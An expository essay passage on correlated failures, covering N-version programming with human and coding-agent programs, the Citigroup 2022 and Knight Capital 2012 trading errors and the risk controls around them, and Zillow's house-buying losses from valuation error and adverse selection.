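They also suggest that testing may increase the proportion of remaining faults that programs share. Compilers and routine tests may catch one person's unusual mistake more easily than a misconception many people hold. If so, a firm could improve each of its programs while the remaining errors became more alike.

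The subjects were students and their programs had at most 1,004 lines, so the size of the effect may differ in industry. But even the most experienced programmer of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had rejected independence only for this one problem and had warned that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but had not claimed that it was useless.

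### How hard inputs make separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown mathematically why programmers who never meet can have correlated failures. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we choose two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the probability of a joint failure:

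E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the average failure rate squared, which would be the joint failure rate if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty between inputs. That variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of programmers get each of them wrong, and everybody gets the rest right. A typical program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails is 10% instead of 0.1%. The difficulty of the problem is enough to make the programs fail together, even without a common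 manual or faulty screen like the checkers had in the shared-cause example.

Voting is still useful in this example. A majority vote of three programs fails on 280 inputs in a million, far more than the three expected if they failed independently but far fewer than the 1,000 for a single program. Voting becomes harmful on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of programmers misunderstand a rule, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

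*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance between how hard an input is for one method and how hard it is for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

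The same reasoning applies to an author and a checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the author's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a higher ratio shared blind spots. A firm could use the ratio to test a second model before relying on it, though Ghanem has not yet measured it for AI systems that build, defend and test the same software.

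Life-critical software must fail extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting programs. They used five agent systems and 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests.

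On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.36 if failures were independent. The programming language made little difference to which inputs caused failures. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 of the 429 inputs, so at least 399 of those inputs must be common to all three languages.

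Identical failures were only slightly less common between programs from different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems.

Most faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

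Another fault arose because the specification did not make clear which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison rounds the numbers, so they can give different answers in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for the angles, but the circle condition seems clear enough, and the programs that got it wrong used the wrong geometry. A clearer specification might remove the angle fault, but the circle fault calls for better tests or a checker with more knowledge of geometry.

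### How much voting helped people and agents

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed on the same input. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

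Voting is only part of the reason the faultless groups did not fail. A group that contains two perfect programs cannot fail, whatever the third does, and 10,296 of the 11,844 faultless groups were of this kind. One very bad program also produced more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173, much closer to the mean for groups.

Nearly all the groups that failed did so in the same way. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same 419 failures. In that case, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of those programs, and 5,452 groups failed in total.

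Knight and Leveson's paper lists how many inputs caused exactly two programs to fail, exactly three and so on, so the same calculation is possible for the human-written programs. If four of the 27 programs fail on an input, for instance, a majority fails in 142 of the 2,925 possible groups of three.

| Per million inputs | 27 human programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
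| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures, majority of three | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

*The means for the human programs and for independent groups of three are calculations from the published counts.*

Taking a majority vote among three programs removed about 95% of failures for the human-written programs but 66% for the agents' programs. The number of joint failures suggests the opposite ranking because it gives the same weight to an input on which two programs fail as to one on which 18 fail. It was ten times the expected figure for the human programs and less than four times for the agents' programs. The human programs' failures were spread over many small clusters, and no input caused more than eight programs to fail. The agents' programs were better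 on average, but their failures were concentrated in one large cluster that a vote often could not correct.

These results come from one task, and the result for the agents depends heavily on one mistake about circles. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of system, model and language only once, and a different selection of models might have produced a smaller cluster. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex system failed, so a group of three from that system alone would not have failed either. A developer could not have learned this from the 200 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs passed them.

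### Five votes on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, which wrote solutions in five languages. The researchers excluded very easy and very hard problems and discarded any solution that failed three basic tests. They defined reliability as the chance that a single program, or the majority of a group, passes every test for a problem.

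Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 when three programs voted and 0.91 when five did. The five-way vote achieved 0.44 of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. That fraction was only 0.24 when all five programs came from one model.

Single-model groups were nevertheless more reliable than mixed ones, at 0.94 against 0.91. This is probably because strong models supplied more of the solutions that passed the basic tests, and therefore made up more of the single-model groups. Adding weak models to a strong one to increase diversity could make the result less reliable.

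Correlation depended most on the model and somewhat on the programming language. Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Programs were more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Some of this correlation must come from differences in difficulty between tests, as Eckhardt and Lee predicted, because the statistical baseline treats all tests of the same type as equally hard. But two programs from one model failed together more often than two from different models, so models also have error patterns of their own.

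Joint failures may understate how often the programs shared a mistake. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they often found the same underlying mistake in programs that failed different tests. Most of their models were small or older, so the exact figures may not hold for the newest systems.

Five votes still cut the failure rate by about a quarter, from 12% to 9%, although the cut would have been more than half if the errors had been independent. Knight and Leveson showed that human programmers also make correlated errors, and voting was still worthwhile in their experiment. N-version programming used to require several teams of programmers, which restricted it to a few critical systems. Coding agents make extra versions much cheaper, so even a modest gain may now justify them if the developer measures how often the versions fail together instead of multiplying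 their failure rates.

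## A trader's typing error at Citigroup and a software error at Knight Capital

The programs in the voting experiments ran on test inputs, so their failures did no harm. A trading firm's software acts on its outputs immediately, so the firm has to stop a mistake while it is still producing trades. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong box on an order screen. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital began the day's trading with new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers, because a technician had missed the eighth. Neither incident involved machine learning. Both firms' systems followed fixed rules, which makes it easier to compare how one person's slip and a program's fault spread, and what stops each.

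### A number in the wrong box

The Citigroup trader worked in London on a desk that sells clients derivatives tracking share prices and trades the shares to offset the risk. On a bank holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on the MSCI World index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader meant to hedge part of the resulting European exposure by selling a basket of shares worth $58 million.

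The order screen had one box for the value of a basket of stocks and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended value in dollars, into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries for a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size of the basket, but looked only at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Any number typed into the wrong box would have reappeared there with a minus sign, so the check depended entirely on the mistaken entry. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

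At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reported in a parallel decision, its *Final Notice* (2024), that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override; the rest were soft blocks, which can be overridden. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks together, and overrode them without reading the list.

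One of those soft warnings was that the whole basket exceeded a $100 million limit. But the system could not calculate the total without market data, so the warning included no figure. The missing data had therefore also weakened a second check, which made this a small common-cause failure. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked OK.

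### What each control stopped

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

*Figures from the FCA, which rounds some of them.*

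The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other orders went to an algorithm that splits a large order into small pieces and trades them through the day, aiming for the volume-weighted average market price. The trading system rejected seven orders, partly by luck, because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday.

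Automatic controls then suspended 242 orders as they traded. A limit on the rate of messages, an obvious defence against runaway software, caused at least 226 of these suspensions. It therefore did much to contain a typing error. A control that suspended a stock when its price moved too far caught only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it in the two years since.

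Human monitoring also failed. The team that monitored these orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave. The covering desk received an alert for each of the 284 incoming orders but passed on none of the alerts. Its staff were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling, and were calling other trading desks and searching the newswires for the reason. A third team monitored signs of disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order was cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

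The trader found the mistake after a risk screen at 09:07 showed a short position of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a long position of $1.075 billion, which would gain if prices rose. The trader went back to the order screen, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. That was about 0.3% of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first trades, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

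The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never installed one in London. The PRA added that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, but not how an order flowed through several of them. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling early. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of Tom Ogg, who advised the PRA.

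Citigroup tightened the limits within days. It added a $4 billion block on baskets, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

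In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS to handle retail investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. These orders would carry a flag, a setting that told SMARS which function to use. Knight's programmers reused a flag that had once started a function called Power Peg. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code on the servers. The programmers intended the new code to replace it, but the flag would still start Power Peg on any server that wasn't updated.

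Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anything started the function again, it would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares had already traded.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

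On the morning of 1 August, before the fault caused any losses, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Some early orders triggered the emails, which went out between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the faulty code processed 212 parent orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second, averaging roughly 100 shares each. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million.

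Knight's mistaken trades went in both directions, like the valuation errors on riverside and hillside houses. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. A manager who looked only at the net position would have seen $350 million, although the positions totaled $6.65 billion.

### A repair that spread the fault

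Senior staff noticed the positions when the market opened. The trades were accumulating in an account for executions that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, but the account also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

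Knight left the router connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, and it is safe if the inputs also go back to their old form. But customers' orders still arrived with the reused flag, which now started Power Peg on all the servers.

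The seven good servers handled flagged orders differently from the eighth, so comparing their outputs could have revealed the fault. Knight used its servers to share the work and had no control that made this comparison. The attempted repair then made all eight servers behave alike, so comparing them would no longer have revealed the fault.

### The two errors side by side

| | Citigroup, 2022 | Knight, 2012 |
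|---|---|---|
| Original mistake | Amount typed in the wrong box | Update missing from one of eight servers |
| Wrong actions | 349 sell orders from one entry | Millions of child orders from 212 parent orders |
| First warning | 711 messages at 08:56, as the trader released the order | 97 emails, starting 89 minutes before the market opened |
| Time to detection | About 11 minutes | Positions noticed at the open; source still unclear as trading continued |
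| Checks in place | Hard and soft blocks, automatic suspensions, two monitoring teams | Checks on orders before the router, a partial price cap, a position monitor with no automatic alerts |
| What ended it | The trader cancelled the orders after about 14 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes |
| Loss | $48 million | Over $460 million |

The comparison does not perfectly isolate human error, because an algorithm carried out Citigroup's order. It turned one typed number into hundreds of orders, all too large by the same factor, so their errors were as correlated as those in Knight's router. The algorithm also slowed the damage by spreading the sale over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold about $1.7 million of shares a second, not much slower than Knight, whose unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. Knight's mistake also began with a human error,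 the technician's omission.

The Citigroup trader's mistake was in a single instruction, so cancelling that instruction ended it, and the trader would probably not have repeated the slip with the next basket. At Knight, the mistake was in the system that processed instructions. Every flagged order that reached the faulty server triggered the error again, and this would have continued the next day.

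The Citigroup trader also knew what the position should have been, so recognised the wrong figure on sight. Nobody at Knight had intended any of the positions in the account, so staff had to work backwards from millions of trades to find the cause, which was in software the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

### Why a limit on the total stops both

A second reader at Citigroup who knew that the desk wanted to sell $58 million would very likely have questioned a total of $196 billion. A second reader can still miss such an error, as Citigroup's $81 trillion near miss showed two years later, but the mistake was visible in one number on one screen. Knight's mistake was in the number of trades. A second reader there would have seen purchases and sales of about 100 shares, most of them ordinary, and could not have kept up with 1,500 a second.

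The SEC found that a simple double-check of Knight's software installation could have identified the missed server and averted the event. A firm that automates its orders should therefore have a second person check changes to the software, since one faulty change affects every order that follows.

A size limit works in both cases because no one has to know the cause of the error. If a fault builds up a position at a rate r and people take a time T to stop it, the position reaches r × T. At Knight's average rate, the position would have reached about $150 million even if staff had stopped the fault within one minute. An automatic limit L stops the growth at roughly L, however fast the system trades. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the trades were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to the router. At the average rate, the account would have passed that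 limit in about a second.

The limit has to apply to the total, and neither firm had a hard limit of that kind. A cap on the value of each order would not have stopped Knight's router, because its individual trades were small. Citigroup had a cap for each stock, but it let through 291 orders with an average value of about $670 million. A limit can also be set relative to a stock's usual trading volume. Citigroup had such a rule for orders that took a different route to the market, cancelling any above 95% of a stock's average daily volume. The FCA found that the same rule would have cancelled every order in the basket.

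The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a control would have been more precise than a cap, because it could have caught a router that traded only twice what a customer had asked for.

Size limits don't stop errors that stay below them. New York's $4 billion limit, nearly 70 times the basket that the London trader had wanted to sell, would have allowed a mistaken sale of $3 billion, twice what Citigroup actually sold. A much lower limit will block legitimate trades, and traders will press for exceptions. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally quoted prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise. A size limit is a weaker defence against that kind of fault, because a quote based on wrong data can be an ordinary size.

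### The rules on limits and kill switches

American rules already required brokers to limit the orders they sent to the market when Knight's router failed. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. According to the SEC's order, a broker with direct access to the market must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer's total, or the broker's own, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

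Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router but few on the orders it sent out, and the SEC held that the rule required a check immediately before orders went to the market. An earlier check can confirm that a customer's order is sensible but cannot detect a fault that arises afterwards. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

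The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. The firm must test away from the live system, and a person designated by senior management must review any material change to that system before it is made.

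This review resembles the check by a second technician that Knight lacked, though it might not have caught Knight's mistake. The new code worked on the seven servers that received it, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved the proposed change. To find the mistake, somebody had to check all eight servers after the installation.

RTS 6 also requires five kinds of control on orders before they reach a trading venue:

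- price collars, which block orders at prices outside a set range;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum volume for each order;
- a limit on the number of messages sent to the venue;
- a throttle on repeated automatic execution, which limits how often a strategy can run.

The throttle and the message limit are closest to what Knight needed, because they count actions instead of checking each one separately. FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for electronic trading, notes that price collars must also work over a period of time as well as on each order.

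In case these controls fail, RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch, or "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly for the trades in their catch-all account. One firm asked whether it needed a single button for all its systems. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine procedures and switches to suit its systems, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once.

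The main advantage of a kill switch is that staff can stop a fault before they understand it. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, it would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, a ninth of the final figure, assuming they built up at a constant rate. The SEC criticised the firm for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. But a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and a manual one does nothing until someone decides to use it. Citigroup's trader took about three and a half minutes from the first sign of trouble to a successful cancellation. Automatic limits have to contain the damage until someone intervenes.

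ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February, gives non-binding guidance on how national regulators should apply these requirements. It draws on a review of firms' controls that began in 2024 in response to "the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics". ESMA does not name Citigroup, but the bank's mistaken orders traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in May 2022. Several of the recommendations address weaknesses that the British regulators found at the bank.

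The briefing requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A trader should have to take an active step to pass a soft block, such as retyping the order's details, which would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to notice the wrong box. If an order sets off several soft blocks, the staff who monitor trading should receive an alert. Traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. Firms should therefore check cumulative totals, according to *Mind the gaps*, Deloitte's analysis of the briefing.

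A trader also cannot override a hard block just by getting a colleague to agree. ESMA says that the firm must first review the limit thoroughly, and that its risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. This is sensibly stricter than a two-person check, because a colleague at the next desk may be looking at the same misleading screen.

The rules also apply when a trader authorises every order but software sets the timing, price or quantity, because ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading. Citigroup's basket was traded algorithmically. Firms that trade without algorithms are not subject to the five controls, but ESMA expects them to have some protection against mistaken orders and encourages them to consider the same controls.

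When a broker lets a client send orders through its systems, the orders must pass both the client's limits and a separate set that only the broker may set or change. The broker may buy the software for its limits from an outside supplier or use controls that the trading venue offers. Both sets of limits could therefore run on the same product, and a fault in that product could disable both. All these limits also apply firm by firm, so they do not measure losses that several trading firms suffer together because their systems made the same choice.

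ESMA also considers trading systems that use AI, which neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions specifically. It wants firms to cover AI in their yearly assessments and to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but ESMA warns that small recalibrations, each too minor to require a retest, can add up to a material change in the model's output that nobody has tested.

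## Zillow's house-buying model, 2021

In the summer of 2021, Zillow, the American property-listings company, bought thousands of homes for more than it later expected to sell them for. Senior staff at Knight had noticed unwanted positions as soon as the market opened, because nobody had ordered them. A pricing error can take longer to notice, because a model can run exactly as designed and still get every price wrong. A firm that buys houses learns of the error only when it tries to resell them.

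### How Zillow Offers made and lost money

Zillow Offers was an iBuyer, a business that uses an automated valuation model to make cash offers for homes. Owners requested an offer online, and if they accepted it, Zillow bought the home, made light renovations and listed it for sale. Owners paid for a faster sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that a home sold through a listing took 91 days on average, whereas iBuyers made offers within hours.

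To set an offer on a home, Zillow had to forecast its sale price three to six months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", which meant earning a small margin on many homes without betting on prices. It aimed to keep its average result within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

Zillow's margins left little room for error. According to an exhibit to Zillow Group's third-quarter 2021 results, the company had paid an average of $354,482 for the homes it sold that quarter and resold them for an average of $386,772. Renovation, holding, selling and interest cost about $25,200 a home. The remaining $7,081 was 1.8% of the sale price, so a sale price 2% lower would have eliminated it.

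Homes sold in the first half of the year had returned about $18,700 each on the same measure. The fall was a warning, but the figure was still positive. It also covered only homes that Zillow had sold, after holding them for an average of 74 days. In the third quarter, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its inventory roughly tripled in those three months, to 9,790 homes.

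On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to recover. The write-down averaged about $31,000 per home in stock, or 7.5% of the stock's cost. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers about two weeks earlier, blaming a labour shortage. Unlike a trading firm's kill switch, this pause did not stop purchases already under contract.

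Zillow lost more than $880 million on its house-buying business in 2021, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022). Its other operations made money, which reduced the whole company's loss to $528 million, as Fortune (2022) reported. Wrong prices explain only part of the $880 million. The third-quarter write-down and the highest estimate of fourth-quarter losses on homes add up to $569 million, and Zillow Group later reported that the fourth-quarter losses were lower than expected. The rest includes staff, marketing, interest and the cost of closing the business.

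On Zillow Group's (2021) earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton mainly blamed the forecasts. The average result per home had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth, both far outside the 2-point range. Barton also said that Zillow had struggled to renovate and resell homes quickly enough, and that only about 10% of serious sellers had accepted its offers. The business needed to be much larger to make consistent profits, but he argued that forecasting errors like these would put too much capital at risk at 10 or 20 times the size.

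### How sellers turn random errors into losses

Suppose a firm buys 10,000 homes worth $300,000 each, and its valuation errors have a standard deviation of 5%, or $15,000. If the errors are independent and owners sell whether the offer is high or low, the average error has a standard deviation of $15,000/√10,000, or $150 a home. A shared overestimate of 3% would cost the firm $9,000 on every home, or $90 million in total.

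The gap between random and shared error widens as the firm buys more homes, which supports Barton's argument about scale. If the firm buys 100,000 homes, the standard deviation of its total random error rises from $1.5 million to about $4.7 million, while the cost of the shared error rises from $90 million to $900 million.

Owners do not sell at any price, however. Suppose each owner knows what the home is worth and accepts only an offer at or above that value. The firm then buys only the homes it has overvalued. If its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of the positive errors is σ√(2/π):

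$15,000 × 0.798 ≈ $12,000

On 10,000 purchases, the firm overpays by about $120 million, more than the shared 3% error cost in the first example. It has to make about 20,000 offers to buy that many homes. Its valuations are unbiased across all 20,000, so an audit of them would find no systematic error in the model. But owners reject the offers that are too low, so the underestimates no longer cancel the overestimates among the homes the firm buys. The random error becomes one-sided, and buying more homes does not reduce the average loss.

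The firm can protect itself by offering less than its estimate, and some owners will accept less than full value to sell quickly. The table shows how much each of these helps.

| Offer below estimate by | Share accepting, if owners want full value | Average overpayment | Share accepting, if owners will take $9,000 less | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $12,000 | 73% | $6,900 |
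| $9,000 | 27% | $9,200 | 50% | $3,000 |
| $18,000 | 12% | $7,300 | 27% | $200 |

*Homes worth $300,000, with independent valuation errors that have a standard deviation of $15,000. Fees and costs are excluded.*

If owners insist on full value, the firm can't eliminate the loss by lowering its offers, because owners will accept only those that are still too high. If owners will take $9,000 less than full value, the firm must offer about 6% below its estimate to break even, and roughly three-quarters of them will refuse.

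A shared error makes selection more expensive. Suppose owners want full value and the firm again makes 20,000 offers, but every valuation is now 3% too high in addition to its random error. The average overpayment rises from about $12,000 to $15,900. The firm also buys about 14,500 homes instead of 10,000, because more of its offers meet the owners' price, and its total loss nearly doubles, to about $231 million. A sudden rise in the share of owners who accept would be a useful warning months before the first resales.

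Real owners know their homes' values only roughly, which weakens the effect. They may also refuse a fair offer to test the open market, so Zillow's 10% acceptance rate does not measure selection. But errors of 5% are realistic. According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, half of the Zestimates, the home valuations on Zillow's website, were wrong by more than 2.65% among homes listed for sale, and half by more than 7.26% among unlisted homes. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviations would be about 4% and 11%. The Zestimate covers only a home's current value, whereas Zillow Offers also had to forecast how the price would change before resale.

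### Evidence from other iBuyers

Economists call this problem adverse selection. It arises when one side of a deal knows more than the other and uses that knowledge to decide whether to trade. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that a quick offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so iBuyers depend on information from the seller.

Buchak and colleagues looked for adverse selection in property records from 2013 to 2018, which included more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers in five American markets. A home's recorded features, its postcode area and the date explained over 80% of the variation in prices for iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% for other deals. Other buyers apparently used information that the iBuyers' models lacked but an owner would know, such as the view or the state of the house next door.

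The iBuyers seem to have recognised the danger. They bought no homes in the quarter that was hardest to value from recorded features, and they earned less on the relatively hard-to-value homes they did buy. They also paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes and resold at a premium of 1.6%, a spread of about 5% before costs. They therefore made a gross profit despite selection, at least on standard homes in a period when prices were mostly rising.

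To estimate how much selection mattered, Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market and fitted it to these records. When they removed the iBuyers' ability to tell good homes from bad ones when their recorded features were the same, the iBuyers' share of sales fell from roughly 5% to just above 1%. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four economists, writes in a Columbia Business School article that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

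The model also suggests that a very fast market is dangerous for iBuyers. If an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale. In a simulation of such a market, about 80% of the homes an iBuyer rated good and bought were poor. The American market was similarly fast in 2021. In June, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes in these conditions, and that Zillow's expansion could be expected to lose money.

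This evidence makes selection a plausible cause of some of Zillow's losses, but it is indirect. The property records end before 2019 and omit the iBuyers' own valuations and the offers that owners refused. Buchak and colleagues also applied their model to Zillow's closure after it happened, in a 2022 revision. Selection alone would not explain Zillow's swing from a large profit per home in the second quarter to a large expected loss two quarters later, unless owners suddenly became much better at spotting generous offers.

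### Opendoor and Redfin in the same market

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, expanded faster than Zillow in absolute terms. It bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, 79% more than in the second, and sold just under 6,000, according to RISMedia. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* counted 27,244 homes sold to iBuyers that quarter, so Opendoor and Zillow together bought about nine in ten of them. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) puts the total at about 28,000, nearly double the previous quarter's.

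Margins fell across the industry at the same time. Zillow reported that the median markup between an iBuyer's purchase and its resale dropped from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and that the typical home sold at a loss in several cities. A 1.8% markup would not have covered the selling costs Zillow reported, which were about 3.4% of the sale price. The drop suggests that the slowdown hurt several firms at once, even though they made their own pricing decisions.

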